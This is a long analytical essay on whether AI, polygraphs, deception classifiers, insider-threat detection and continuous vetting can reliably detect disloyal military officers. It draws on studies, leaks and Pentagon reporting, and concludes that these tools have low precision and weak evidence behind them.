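These results apply only partly to an officer under watch. The tests concern people who want to speak freely while hiding their identity or personal details such as their age. The officer signs his messages and hides his political opinions, which he can do by never writing about politics. A model could still guess his opinions from his religion or home region, but it would then tend to make the same guess about everyone with his background. The ruler already has those facts in the personnel file and can use them without a language model, as Syria's rulers did when they favored Alawite commanders.

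### The Digital Dictator's Dilemma

When people hide their views, they make the data a government might use to train its models less reliable. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*. Suppose a government trains a model on posts that people wrote while afraid of punishment. Many of the government's critics wrote something bland or nothing at all, an example of preference falsification (publicly expressing a political view other than the one privately held). The training data therefore contain few examples of real dissent and many harmless posts by dissidents. More repression makes the data less informative and the model worse.

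Yang tested this on censorship. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he first scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a political-sensitivity model built by a Chinese social media company. The abstract reports that AI became less accurate at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression. The drop was larger during crises, when people reveal what they really think.

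That last result is bad news for a ruler, who most needs to know about his officers' loyalty in a crisis. But Yang measured how well AI censors posts, not how well it finds disloyal people, so applying his result to an army is an extrapolation. The same mechanism seems likely to apply there, because officers have at least as much reason as other citizens to watch what they write.

Better technology may solve only part of the problem. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that new algorithms, more computing power and more data are not enough, but he explains in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that data from democracies can supply the information that repression removes at home. The open internet contains plenty of frank criticism of dictators, much of it by exiles, so a language model trained on it could probably recognise the same complaints in an officer's messages. If a disloyal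 officer writes only about shift rotas and football, however, the messages would contain no complaints for the model to recognise.

### Party, grievance and willingness to act

Claims that AI can detect political attitudes may refer to party support, grievances against the leader, or willingness to act on those grievances. The evidence is best for party support, and it comes mainly from Americans who were not hiding theirs. A model can pick out messages that express anger at the government, but detecting anger that a person has kept to himself is a different task, and Yang's work gives a reason to expect models to do poorly at it. None of these studies measured willingness to act, which matters most to a ruler.

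Even a perfect test of political attitudes would be a poor way to predict obedience. A colonel who detests the president may still obey him to protect his pension, and one who voted for the president may still refuse to fire on a crowd.

Suppose that 2,000 of an army's 10,000 officers privately dislike the ruler, and that 5 per cent of them would refuse an order to shoot protesters, compared with 0.5 per cent of the other 8,000. That makes 100 refusers among those who dislike him and 40 among the rest. A system that identified every private opinion correctly would flag 2,000 officers to find 100 of the 140 refusers, giving it a recall of 71 per cent but a precision of only 5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but even a perfect model of attitudes would flag many officers who would obey, unless nearly everyone who disliked the ruler was also ready to disobey him.

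A ministry could try to train a model to predict whether an officer will refuse an order, without first inferring his attitudes. It would need many past cases of refusal, and most armies have few. Refusal also depends on the order and on how other soldiers respond to it. An officer's earlier messages contain neither, and he may not know himself what he would do.

### Geedge Networks and the prediction of dissent

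At least one company, Geedge Networks, has tried to predict what people will do. Geedge is a Chinese firm that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for monitoring and censoring the internet. Barnes (2026) reported on its efforts in the New York Times article *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*. The evidence comes from a September 2025 leak of documents and software from Geedge and a related laboratory called MESA. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) puts the size of the leak at 572 GiB.

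In early 2024, Geedge's researchers were working on behavioural profiles built from telecommunications, social media and location data, according to Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*. NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* reports that meeting records mention using AI to "identify their intent". In the fullest analysis, *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) of Vanderbilt University conclude that Geedge wanted to anticipate what people it considered "harmful" might do next, and with whom.

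The documents are good evidence of what Geedge wanted to build, but not that it succeeded. NDTV Profit reports no evidence that the company has deployed the predictive technology, and Benson and Goldstein accept that its accuracy is unclear and may disappoint its designers. They found that Geedge's researchers complained in 2024 of a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The company then shifted towards knowledge graphs, an older kind of database that records people, things and the links between them.

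Benson and Goldstein take this as a sign that American export controls slowed the work, and they recommend stricter ones. The controls may well have slowed it, but if Yang is right, Geedge also needed reliable examples of people who hid their intentions and later acted on them, which more chips would not have provided.

The reporting concerns Chinese citizens, not officials or soldiers. A government that used such a system on its own staff would start with better records, including years of appraisals and work messages. But the staff would know their employer kept those records, and would have had their whole careers to learn what to leave out of them.

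## Lie detectors, faces and voices as tests of loyalty

If an officer keeps his opinions out of his messages, a ministry can still call him in and question him. Security services have used the polygraph, or lie detector, in such interviews for decades, and the Pentagon has worked on AI that would also analyse an interviewee's words, voice and face. With a test that caught lies reliably, a ruler could learn opinions that don't appear in written records, because the officer could no longer protect himself by staying silent or giving bland answers.

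### What a polygraph measures

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. If the person reacts more strongly to the questions that matter, the examiner infers that he is lying, on the theory that liars are afraid of being caught and that fear shows in the body. But a truthful person may be just as afraid of not being believed, and no known bodily reaction occurs only when people lie.

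The standard scientific review is still *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which a committee of the US National Research Council wrote with staff screening in mind. It cites evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think them guilty. A loyal officer from a rebellious province may therefore fail a loyalty test because he knows the examiner distrusts people from there. Liars can also alter their readings on purpose, though the committee could not establish how often this would fool an examiner trained to look for it.

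A National Research Council committee used 57 studies to estimate the polygraph's accuracy. Its measure was the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. The median score was 0.86, and the middle half of the results fell between 0.81 and 0.91. The committee concluded that the polygraph does much better than chance when the questions concern a known event, but that these studies almost certainly overstate its accuracy in real investigations. Most of the studies used mock crimes, in which little happened to anyone who failed.

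Screening is harder because there is no known event to ask about. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer, but "Did you ever reveal classified information?" may worry a conscientious employee who once said too much at dinner. The committee judged that the polygraph is almost certainly less accurate for screening than for investigating specific events. It found only one field study that bore directly on screening job applicants, and that study was flawed.

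The committee imagined giving 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than it thought a polygraph could achieve. The last column is calculated from the committee's figures.

| Where the examiners set the threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
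| To spare most loyal employees | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

A further problem with testing for future disobedience is that a polygraph can at best show whether someone believes his own answer, and an officer may not know whether he would fire on a crowd. The committee raised a similar objection to testing job applicants. Examiners use answers about past conduct, such as drug use, to predict different conduct later, such as spying, but the committee found no plausible theory connecting the two.

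### What AI adds to the interview

In the interview, AI could score the polygraph's signals more consistently than an examiner does, or look for signs of lying that a polygraph doesn't record. The committee considered the first use in 2003 and expected only modest gains, because a better reading of someone's pulse still doesn't reveal why it rose.

To build a lie detector that learns from examples, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false and turn each one into numbers. The numbers might represent word choice or the amount of detail in a transcript, pitch and loudness in a recording, or movements of the eyes, eyebrows and lips in a video. Voice-stress systems treat pitch and loudness as signs of strain. The researchers then train a classifier, a program that learns which patterns go with lies and uses them to judge new statements.

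*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of this work on text, combined the results of 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of research. The average accuracy was 74.4 per cent where half the statements were lies and guessing would score 50 per cent. That is well above the roughly 54 per cent that people usually achieve unaided, but close to the 70 per cent or so that trained people reach by scoring statements by hand against a checklist. Large language models did slightly worse than the older statistical methods, probably because researchers mostly prompted them instead of training them for the task.

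Accuracy in a loyalty interview would probably be lower than even 74 per cent. The most common task in these studies was spotting fake reviews, and only 12 per cent of the research reports used statements whose truth someone could fully check. Accuracy fell by 4.7 percentage points on average when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset from its training data, and Loconte and colleagues cite cases where it fell to chance. In one of them, a classifier that could detect lies about opinions failed on lies about intentions, which a ruler would ask about. The classifiers also performed badly when lies and truths were unequally common. When nine statements in ten were of the same kind, they averaged 83.6 per cent, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 90 per cent.

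Language models do much worse than trained classifiers when asked who is lying. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four models 700 statements, including court testimony, hotel reviews and interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, about as often as people are. The most accurate of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was released in 2026, so the result isn't limited to old models, though stronger ones have come out since.

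Markowitz and Levine also gave the models one of seven psychological theories of lying to work from. The choice of theory had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 51 to 59 per cent, but it greatly changed how often the models judged statements to be true, from 32 per cent with one theory to 88 per cent with another. An interior ministry could therefore make a model flag more officers as liars by changing its instructions, without making it any better at identifying which of them had lied.

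The same two researchers had earlier tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash (Markowitz and Levine, 2025, *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*). In the best of 12 studies, the model was right 57.7 per cent of the time. MSUToday (2025), the news site of Markowitz's university, reports that in one study the model recognised 85.8 per cent of lies but only 19.5 per cent of truthful statements. A security service that quoted only the 85.8 per cent would appear to have an excellent lie detector, but the detector would wrongly accuse about four out of five honest officers.

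Adding the face and voice has not clearly helped. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *SVC 2025*, describe a competition in which teams built systems to detect lies from video and sound. The organisers tested how well the systems transferred between settings such as courtrooms, laboratories and game shows, and the best of 21 teams got 62.4 per cent right. Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *SVC 2026*, report that the next year's winner reached 71.4 per cent with a system that turned facial movements into written descriptions and had a language model interpret them. The runner-up got 57.6 per cent but had an F1 score of only 0.08, which suggests that it gave nearly every clip the same label. One good result is not enough to show that the winning method would work on officers, for whom the stakes are higher than on a game show.

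Human reviewers don't necessarily correct the software's mistakes, and they are a poor safeguard for either the ruler or the officer if they can't tell a good model from a bad one. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged statements with advice from a model. When the model scored 0.90 on the same accuracy index used for the polygraph, the people scored only 0.76, so they would have done better to accept its verdicts. They scored 0.57 when advised by a model that was barely better than chance.

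### Can software read emotions from a face?

Some systems try to detect emotions rather than lies. The software first measures facial movements, such as a raised lip corner, and then assigns an emotion to them. Scientists disagree mostly about the second step.

In a 2019 review of the research, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues set out the main objection to inferring emotions from faces. They accepted that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people are often angry without scowling, and they also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke. How people express a feeling also varies with culture and situation. Software can therefore detect a scowl correctly and still be wrong that the person is angry.

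Defenders such as Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner reply that this objection applies mainly to an outdated theory, in which each of about six emotions has one fixed expression. They study many more expressions and consider context. In 2021 they and their colleagues used machine learning on millions of online videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but a pattern across millions of videos doesn't show what a particular officer is feeling in an interview, as a loyalty test would need to.

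Another theory, associated with the psychologist Paul Ekman, is that hidden emotions leak out in "microexpressions" too brief to control. On this theory the leaks should be clearest when the stakes are high, so supporters can object that laboratory studies of trivial lies don't test it fairly. Polygraph examiners make a similar argument about frightened suspects, but the National Research Council found neither a compelling theory nor clear evidence to support that argument. David Markowitz, who co-wrote the two language-model studies, says there is very little evidence that emotions leak through microexpressions.

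Even if the software read emotions correctly, an officer's fear when an examiner mentioned the president would not prove disloyalty, because loyal officers can be afraid of a president too. Researchers in Hefei, China, have nevertheless claimed to measure party members' loyalty partly from their faces. The EU has banned most emotion recognition at work.

### The Pentagon's polygraphs

The Pentagon, which had used polygraphs against press leaks before, began a new round of tests in the spring of 2025. It paused them after Patrick Weaver, an adviser to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, complained to the White House that he and his team might have to take one, according to *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks*, a Washington Post report in The Spokesman-Review. In July, The New York Times reported that the FBI had asked some employees during polygraph tests whether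 they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. This is close to a test of personal loyalty. An employee knows whether he has criticised Patel, so he can more easily give a true or false answer to this question than to one about his future obedience.

By October 2025 the Pentagon had drafted a plan for random polygraph tests among more than 5,000 people in the defense secretary's office and the Joint Staff, from generals to administrative assistants. Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, told The Washington Post that the plan seemed meant more to ensure loyalty to the leadership than to counter foreign espionage. Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, citing The New York Times, reports that investigators tested about 50 officers and civilians on the Joint Staff in August 2026 over leaks about the Iran war and depleted munitions.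 These reports describe ordinary polygraphs, not AI.

Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) describes declassified slides from 2021 to 2025. The slides show that the Air Force, university laboratories and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for security clearances, had been developing AI models to detect emotion and "deceptive speech" since 2019. The Air Force trained an early model on text from sources including Twitter and Reddit. A flowchart from May 2025 shows a computer-generated interviewer questioning an applicant while a camera and microphone send data to language models that gauge the applicant's emotional state. A human investigator watches and types in questions for the avatar to ask.

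In July 2026 an unnamed Pentagon official told Defense News, in a story carried by Military Times, that the models had learned mainly from volunteers in laboratory studies. The official called the AI a "force multiplier" for investigators and said it would not replace them. DCSA had also tried a commercial system that tries to detect lies from pupil size and eye movements. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* reports that tests at the Defense Intelligence Agency produced mixed results, and that DCSA's research centre then commissioned a new algorithm for the system.

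DCSA said in a statement reported by Military Times in October 2026 that its active research on modernising the polygraph does not include generative AI, large language models, voice analysis, or analysis of facial movements and microexpressions. These exclusions cover much of what the May 2025 flowchart shows. But DCSA did not address the slides' other models, which look for deceptive patterns in speech and writing. It said it would keep watching the excluded technologies for possible later use, and it declined to explain why it had left out the voice and face tools.

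Software that scores bodily signals is not on DCSA's list of exclusions either. The Pentagon has requested $6.42 million for fiscal 2027 and about $30.3 million through 2031 for a programme it calls Polygraph Next, according to Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector*. The money would fund machine-learning scores and contactless sensors, and the programme's stated purposes are vetting staff and detecting insider threats. The programme will therefore most likely produce an automated polygraph with the same basic weakness as the old one.

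### Tests that work because people believe in them

Loyalty monitoring can deter people just because they believe it works, and a lie detector can also make them confess. The National Research Council treats both effects as separate from the test's accuracy, and expects them wherever people think the test will expose them and fear the consequences. Psychologists can produce a similar effect with a "bogus pipeline", an inert machine that the subject believes is a lie detector. The Council found no evidence that real polygraphs draw out more confessions than these fake ones.

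Many people volunteer damaging information when a polygraph examiner asks them to explain a reaction, the Federation of American Scientists (2012) explains, and examiners rely on this. The Pentagon carried out more than 43,000 polygraph tests in one year around 2010, mostly to screen staff. In the Hindustan Times article, a former CIA officer recalls seeing strong job applicants mention old drug use or undeclared relationships after an examiner suggested that something looked odd. An officer might similarly admit to talking with a critic of the ruler, even though no software had detected the conversation. AI could make such admissions more common if officers assume that a newer machine must detect more.

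Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, thinks such tests serve mainly to intimidate when a government fears leaks and disloyalty, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026). If she is right, a government may keep using them despite their poor accuracy. But the Council expected evidence of a test's inaccuracy to undermine its usefulness in the long run, so a ruler has a reason to keep the error rate secret.

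The Council was more worried that security officials would believe in the test themselves and relax their other precautions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying, and the FBI did not arrest him until 1994.

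## Insider-threat detection as a proxy for detecting disloyalty

Insider-threat detection monitors what employees do, such as which files they copy and when they log on, and doesn't require knowing what they think. Aldrich Ames passed his polygraphs, but he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a CIA salary of less than $70,000. Colleagues hunting for a traitor eventually matched his bank deposits to the dates of his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Companies and governments developed insider-threat detection to catch thieves, spies and saboteurs, and a ruler could buy much of the technology ready-made. Whether it would help him depends on how closely the behavior of officers who will later refuse an order resembles that of the people it was designed to catch.

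### How a system scores unusual behaviour

Insider-threat detection starts with activity logs, which record when each employee logs on, which files he opens, what he copies to a USB drive, which websites he visits and whom he emails. Software usually turns the logs into daily counts. It then estimates what is normal for each person, or for people in the same job, scores each day by how far it departs from normal, and sends the highest-scoring days to analysts.

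A simple version takes each count x, subtracts the person's usual daily average m, and divides by the standard deviation s, which measures how much the count usually varies. This gives z = (x − m)/s. The day's anomaly score adds up the squares:

S = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²

Suppose the system tracks three activities for an army captain, and he has an unusual Tuesday.

| Activity | Usual average (m) | Usual variation (s) | Tuesday (x) | z | z² |
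|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins after hours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Files copied to a USB drive | 2 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 36 |
| Emails to outside addresses | 10 | 4 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

His score is 45.25, while his ordinary days average 3, so he goes near the top of the analysts' list. He may be stealing files or preparing a briefing for another base. Comparing him with other captains would help, because if they all copied about 14 files that day for an exercise, the largest part of his score would disappear. But if the analysts can review 20 people a day, the system will send them the 20 highest scores even when nobody has done anything wrong.

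More elaborate systems follow the same logic. An autoencoder, for example, is a neural network that compresses a record of someone's activity and then reconstructs it. Because it is trained on normal activity, it reconstructs unusual activity badly, and the size of the error is the anomaly score.

### The CERT datasets

Researchers need examples of malicious insiders to test these systems, but organisations rarely share logs of their own staff. Most researchers therefore use the synthetic CERT datasets, which Carnegie Mellon University and the company ExactData created for a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain in *Bridging the Gap* how they simulated a large organisation's computer logs over 500 days and inserted a few malicious insiders, using scenarios written with advice from counter-intelligence experts.

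In one scenario, an employee starts logging in after hours, uses a removable drive and uploads data to WikiLeaks before leaving. In another, an employee looks for a job with a competitor and takes data with them. In a third, a system administrator steals his supervisor's password and sends an alarming email to the whole staff. None of the five scenarios in the later version involves someone refusing an instruction.

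The versions differ greatly in how common insiders are. Release 4.2 has 70 insiders among 1,000 users, or about one in 14, and release 6.2 has five among 4,000, or one in 800. *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes* describes the earlier release as a "dense needles" dataset with an unrealistically high amount of malicious activity. Still, Jurišić and Tomičić (2026), in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, found that nearly half of the 131 studies they reviewed used release 4.2, while less than a quarter used release 6.2.

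### How well the detectors do

Early studies often used hidden Markov models, which treat a person's actions as a sequence and flag unlikely sequences. From 2017 many researchers turned to LSTMs, neural networks that can connect a download on Monday with an upload on Friday. Others later mapped the links between people, devices and files, so that a detector could flag someone opening a file unrelated to his job. Jurišić and Tomičić conclude that choosing what to count has mattered more than the model's complexity. Well-tuned methods based on decision trees often did about as well as deep learning and used much less computing power.

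Many published scores are high, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9 per cent accurate on release 6.2. Recent results for precision and recall are modest. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) describes a system that combines evidence from several kinds of log. On release 4.2 it had a recall of 81.4 per cent and a precision of 57.6 per cent. These figures are consistent with catching 57 of the 70 insiders and flagging 42 innocent people. The system was much worse at identifying the days on which someone had misbehaved, with a precision of 22.5 per cent in its best configuration.

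Language models can read log entries as text, and some researchers train them further on examples of normal and malicious activity. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two general-purpose models on 381 normal logs and four insider-threat logs. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of the normal logs, and GPT-4o about 45 per cent. The reported precision implies that both models caught nearly all the insider-threat logs, but GPT-4o raised so many false alarms that it would be little help to an analyst.

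Results are hard to find for language models tested on data with release 6.2's proportion of insiders, five among 4,000 people. The last column of this table therefore estimates each system's precision at that proportion, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

| System | Insiders in its own test | Recall | Precision | Precision at 5 in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined log evidence | 70 of 1,000 users | 81% | 57.6% | 2.2% |
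| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4 of 385 logs | about 100% (implied) | 9.4% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 4 of 385 logs | about 100% (implied) | 2.3% | 0.3% |

The estimates are rough because one test scored people and the other scored logs. Both language models are old, and newer ones would probably raise fewer false alarms. But the lower base rate alone removes nearly all of the log system's precision.

Even a correct flag is of limited use to an investigator who can't find out what prompted it. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) tested explanations of the inner workings of language models trained on release 4.2. One result from a small model held in only one of three versions retrained from a different random starting point, and in neither of two models from other developers. An officer's interrogators could therefore be relying on an explanation that would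 have been different if the engineers had trained the same system again.

### Why high scores may not carry over

Raising the proportion of insiders in the test data can make a detector look much better than it is. Researchers often add artificial insiders or discard innocent users to give a model a more even mix to learn from, which is reasonable in training but misleading in testing. In a test with as many insiders as innocent people, the log system's error rates would give it a precision of about 95 per cent.

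Information can also leak from the training data into the test data. If a researcher divides the days at random, the model may be trained on some of an insider's days and tested on others. It may then recognise his computer or his favourite websites, which would not help it find a new thief. Jurišić and Tomičić found no consistent practice for dividing the data or for deciding how many innocent examples to keep, and they consider it nearly impossible to tell which method is best. They also found that studies rarely report how many alerts an analyst would have to review to find one insider.

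Dividing the data by person doesn't fully solve this, because the insiders in release 4.2 follow a few scenarios, each repeated many times. A model trained on several simulated employees who visit job sites and fill a USB drive should detect the next one who does. It may still miss someone who steals by a method the dataset's designers didn't think of.

The most serious limitation for loyalty monitoring is that the simulated employees only have the motives their designers gave them. Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so they chose most of the settings largely ad hoc. They gave each employee a hidden level of job satisfaction and made unhappy employees less punctual. A detector that finds unhappy employees by their lateness is relying on this rule, which may or may not hold in a real office. Glasser and Lindauer say that their data can't confirm theories about how malicious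 people behave. The data can be used to test whether a detector finds the heaviest users of USB drives, but not whether those users are more likely to be thieves.

The simulated emails are even less useful for studying attitudes. Glasser and Lindauer assembled them from words, and later whole sentences, from Wikipedia articles, and warn that the text is unsuitable for testing software that detects feelings. The emails don't express anyone's real resentment, so a language model can't use them to identify a resentful officer.

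Some later datasets fix part of the problem. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues inserted fictional attacks into records of real people's computer use, which makes the innocent activity realistic. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) presents a synthetic benchmark and notes that CERT contains no chat threads or other records typical of a modern office. The insiders in both datasets still follow a script.

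### Continuous vetting in the United States

The largest programme for which figures are public is the continuous vetting of Americans with security clearances. It replaces investigations that the government used to repeat every several years. Defense One (2025) reports that about four million clearance holders are now enrolled. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*, automated checks draw on criminal, terrorism and financial databases and on public records, and staff at DCSA, the Pentagon's vetting agency, then decide whether an alert is valid and worth investigating. These checks mostly compare names with records, so they are simpler than systems that score departures from normal behaviour.

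The alerts are overwhelmingly about money and crime. ClearanceJobs' *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics* gives official figures up to June 2019, when the programme covered about 1.35 million people. It breaks down roughly 55,600 alerts by type:

| Reason for alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Financial problems | 30,858 | 55% |
| Criminal conduct | 14,426 | 26% |
| Alcohol | 5,149 | 9% |
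| Drugs | 4,204 | 8% |
| Sexual behaviour | 813 | 1–2% |
| Allegiance to the United States | 183 | 0.3% |
| Personal conduct | 9 | less than 0.1% |

The allegiance category is the closest to disloyalty, though it concerns loyalty to the country, not to the president. ClearanceJobs noted that the Pentagon's office for clearance appeals had had no cases involving allegiance in the previous four years. Some of the 183 alerts may still have been correct, because an agency can resolve a case without an appeal. But so few alerts in a programme covering more than a million people suggest either that disloyalty is very rare or that credit reports and arrest records are a poor way to find it.

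Continuous vetting finds things that officials didn't know. DCSA (2021) counted 44,000 valid alerts and classed 19,000 of them (43 per cent) as actionable. Most of these actionable alerts involved crime or money, and together they concerned about 16,000 people. The five main reasons for denying or revoking contractors' clearances that year were criminal conduct, finances, personal conduct, drugs and alcohol.

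As the programme has grown, reviewing the alerts has become a burden. Alerts rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 to over 100,000 in the third quarter of fiscal 2025, according to *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, estimates from an official chart that actionable alerts had fallen to about 50,000 by early 2026. But the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the queue of alerts needing fuller investigation grew from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter of 2026.

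The Department of Homeland Security, the only department that has given a breakdown of its alerts by risk, handled more than 500,000 in a recent quarter and rated 92 per cent of them low risk and 2 per cent high risk, according to Jamison (2026) in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*. Its total is several times the government-wide figure, so agencies evidently count alerts in different ways.

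None of these figures measures how often an alert was right. *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee* observes that nobody publishes how often an alert leads to action against the employee. People outside the government can't calculate recall either, because that would require knowing about the spies and leakers the checks missed. GAO's testimony covers the computer system's cost and schedule and how long clearances take, not whether the alerts identify the right people.

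### The National Guard before the 2021 inauguration

After rioters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, about 25,000 National Guard members came to Washington to protect Joe Biden's inauguration two weeks later. The Associated Press reported in *Fears of insider attack at inauguration* (2021) that officials feared one of the soldiers might attack the event, so the FBI vetted all of them. This vetting was much closer to a test of loyalty than a check for unpaid debts, and its purpose was to protect an elected government.

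The Guard removed 12 people from inauguration security, or about one in 2,000. The FBI's vetting flagged ten of them. The other two had made inappropriate comments or sent inappropriate texts, but the database checks did not find them. Task & Purpose's *Army pulls 12 National Guardsmen from inauguration security amid increased vetting* reports that one was identified through his chain of command and the other through an anonymous tip.

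It is unclear how many of those ten posed any threat. *12 Guard Troops Sent Home from Inauguration Duty* (2021) quotes Pentagon spokesman Jonathan Hoffman as saying that the reasons were not necessarily related to extremism and could include anything in a criminal history check. But *National Guard pulls 12 members from inauguration* (2021), from DW, cites officials who said the soldiers had militia ties or had posted extremist views. Commanders removed the soldiers before establishing whether they were a threat, and Hoffman said they would "ask questions later."

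The Guard could remove people on suspicion with little disruption, because it had nearly 25,000 others and needed them for only a few days. A ruler who applied the same rule to his officers every week would lose many people he needed. The inauguration passed without an insider attack, but such attacks are so rare that this is almost no evidence of whether the vetting worked.

### What carries over to loyalty

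The case for using insider-threat detection against disloyal officials is strongest for leaks. Someone who passes documents to a journalist first has to obtain them, and copying hundreds of files looks much the same in a log whether the motive is money or exposing a crime. But an official who photographs a few pages he reads every day may leave no unusual record.

Desertion and shirking also leave some traces, though these are harder to interpret. A soldier planning to flee may empty his bank account, but one who deserts from guard duty, as several East German sentries did, may do nothing beforehand except wait for a quiet night. An official who closes fewer cases than usual may be working slowly on purpose, or may have a sick child.

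An officer who intends to refuse an order may do nothing unusual until the order comes. He logs on at the same time, copies the same few files and gets an anomaly score close to his average. If he has disliked the ruler for years, that dislike already shapes the behaviour that the system treats as normal for him. If a pay cut turns a whole regiment against the ruler, comparing each officer with his colleagues may make them all look normal. Analysts could compare the regiment with others or with its own past, but the change would have to show up in the activities they count. (Officers who coordinate a refusal have to communicate, which creates a different kind of evidence.)

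A defender of the method could reply that the system could look for resentment, since it often comes before both theft and disobedience. Language models can recognise resentment when people express it. In *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection through Data Synthesis and Analysis* (2025), human and model ratings of the sentiment in 385 job reviews, some of them synthetic, differed widely in only five cases. This suggests that a model can tell when a review is angry, but it doesn't show that angry reviewers go on to harm their employers. People also refuse orders for reasons other than resentment. An officer who refuses an order because it is illegal may be punctual, free of debt and content with his job.

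Officials who run such programmes tend to claim less for them. In Sternstein (2026), *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, David Cattler, who led DCSA until September 2025, says automated tools help human analysts "assess context and intent". But when an officer's intention has left no trace, analysts have as much difficulty detecting it as the software does.

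Continuous vetting could still help a ruler control officers he already distrusts. Jones puts the American rate at about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, vetting 10,000 officers would produce about 450 alerts a year, mostly over debts and arrests. Each alert would give the ruler the same kind of leverage as evidence of bribes.

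## Monitoring of employees in companies and civil services

Security agencies publish little about how monitoring changes the behaviour of the people they watch, but researchers have studied its effects on ordinary employees since the 1980s. Like a ministry that monitors its officers, a company owns the computers its staff work on, decides what to record and can dismiss people over what it finds. Researchers can also compare monitored employees with unmonitored ones, which would be hard to arrange in an army.

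### What employers record and predict

The simplest products record what happens on a screen. A marketing company in Florida installed software that takes a screenshot of each employee's desktop every ten minutes and logs the time spent on each activity, according to a Harvard Business Review article that EQ Consultants (2022) reposted. Other products count keystrokes or track a phone's location. These products mostly measure whether someone is working.

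Some products analyse what employees write. Message scanning searches emails and chats for things the employer forbids, such as harassment or leaks of client data. Sentiment analysis scores how positive or negative the writing is, and an employer can combine the scores to see how a department reacted to a pay freeze. Aware, an American firm whose customers have included Walmart and Starbucks, has said that its sentiment tool reports on groups and can't name individuals. Even group scores might help a ruler see which regiment was getting angrier.

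Employers use flight-risk prediction to estimate which employees are about to resign. They train a classifier on the records of former staff, such as pay and time since last promotion, and use it to score current staff. IBM's chief executive said in 2019 that its software could predict resignations with 95 per cent accuracy. But at a company that loses 10 per cent of its staff each year, predicting that everyone will stay would be 90 per cent accurate. A large company does have thousands of past resignations to learn from, far more than the number of refused orders on which most armies could train a classifier.

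### How common monitoring is

The best international figures on these tools come from an OECD survey, published in 2025, which asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 uses of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 per cent of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, and 76 per cent said it had ten or more. In France, Germany, Italy and Spain, between 76 and 81 per cent of managers reported at least one, but firms most often had three to five.

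Of the 15 uses, the closest to loyalty monitoring is checking the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails", in the OECD's words. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that 55 per cent of American firms in the survey monitor workers' conversations. Many of these firms may only be checking calls with customers, so the figure doesn't show how many look for discontent.

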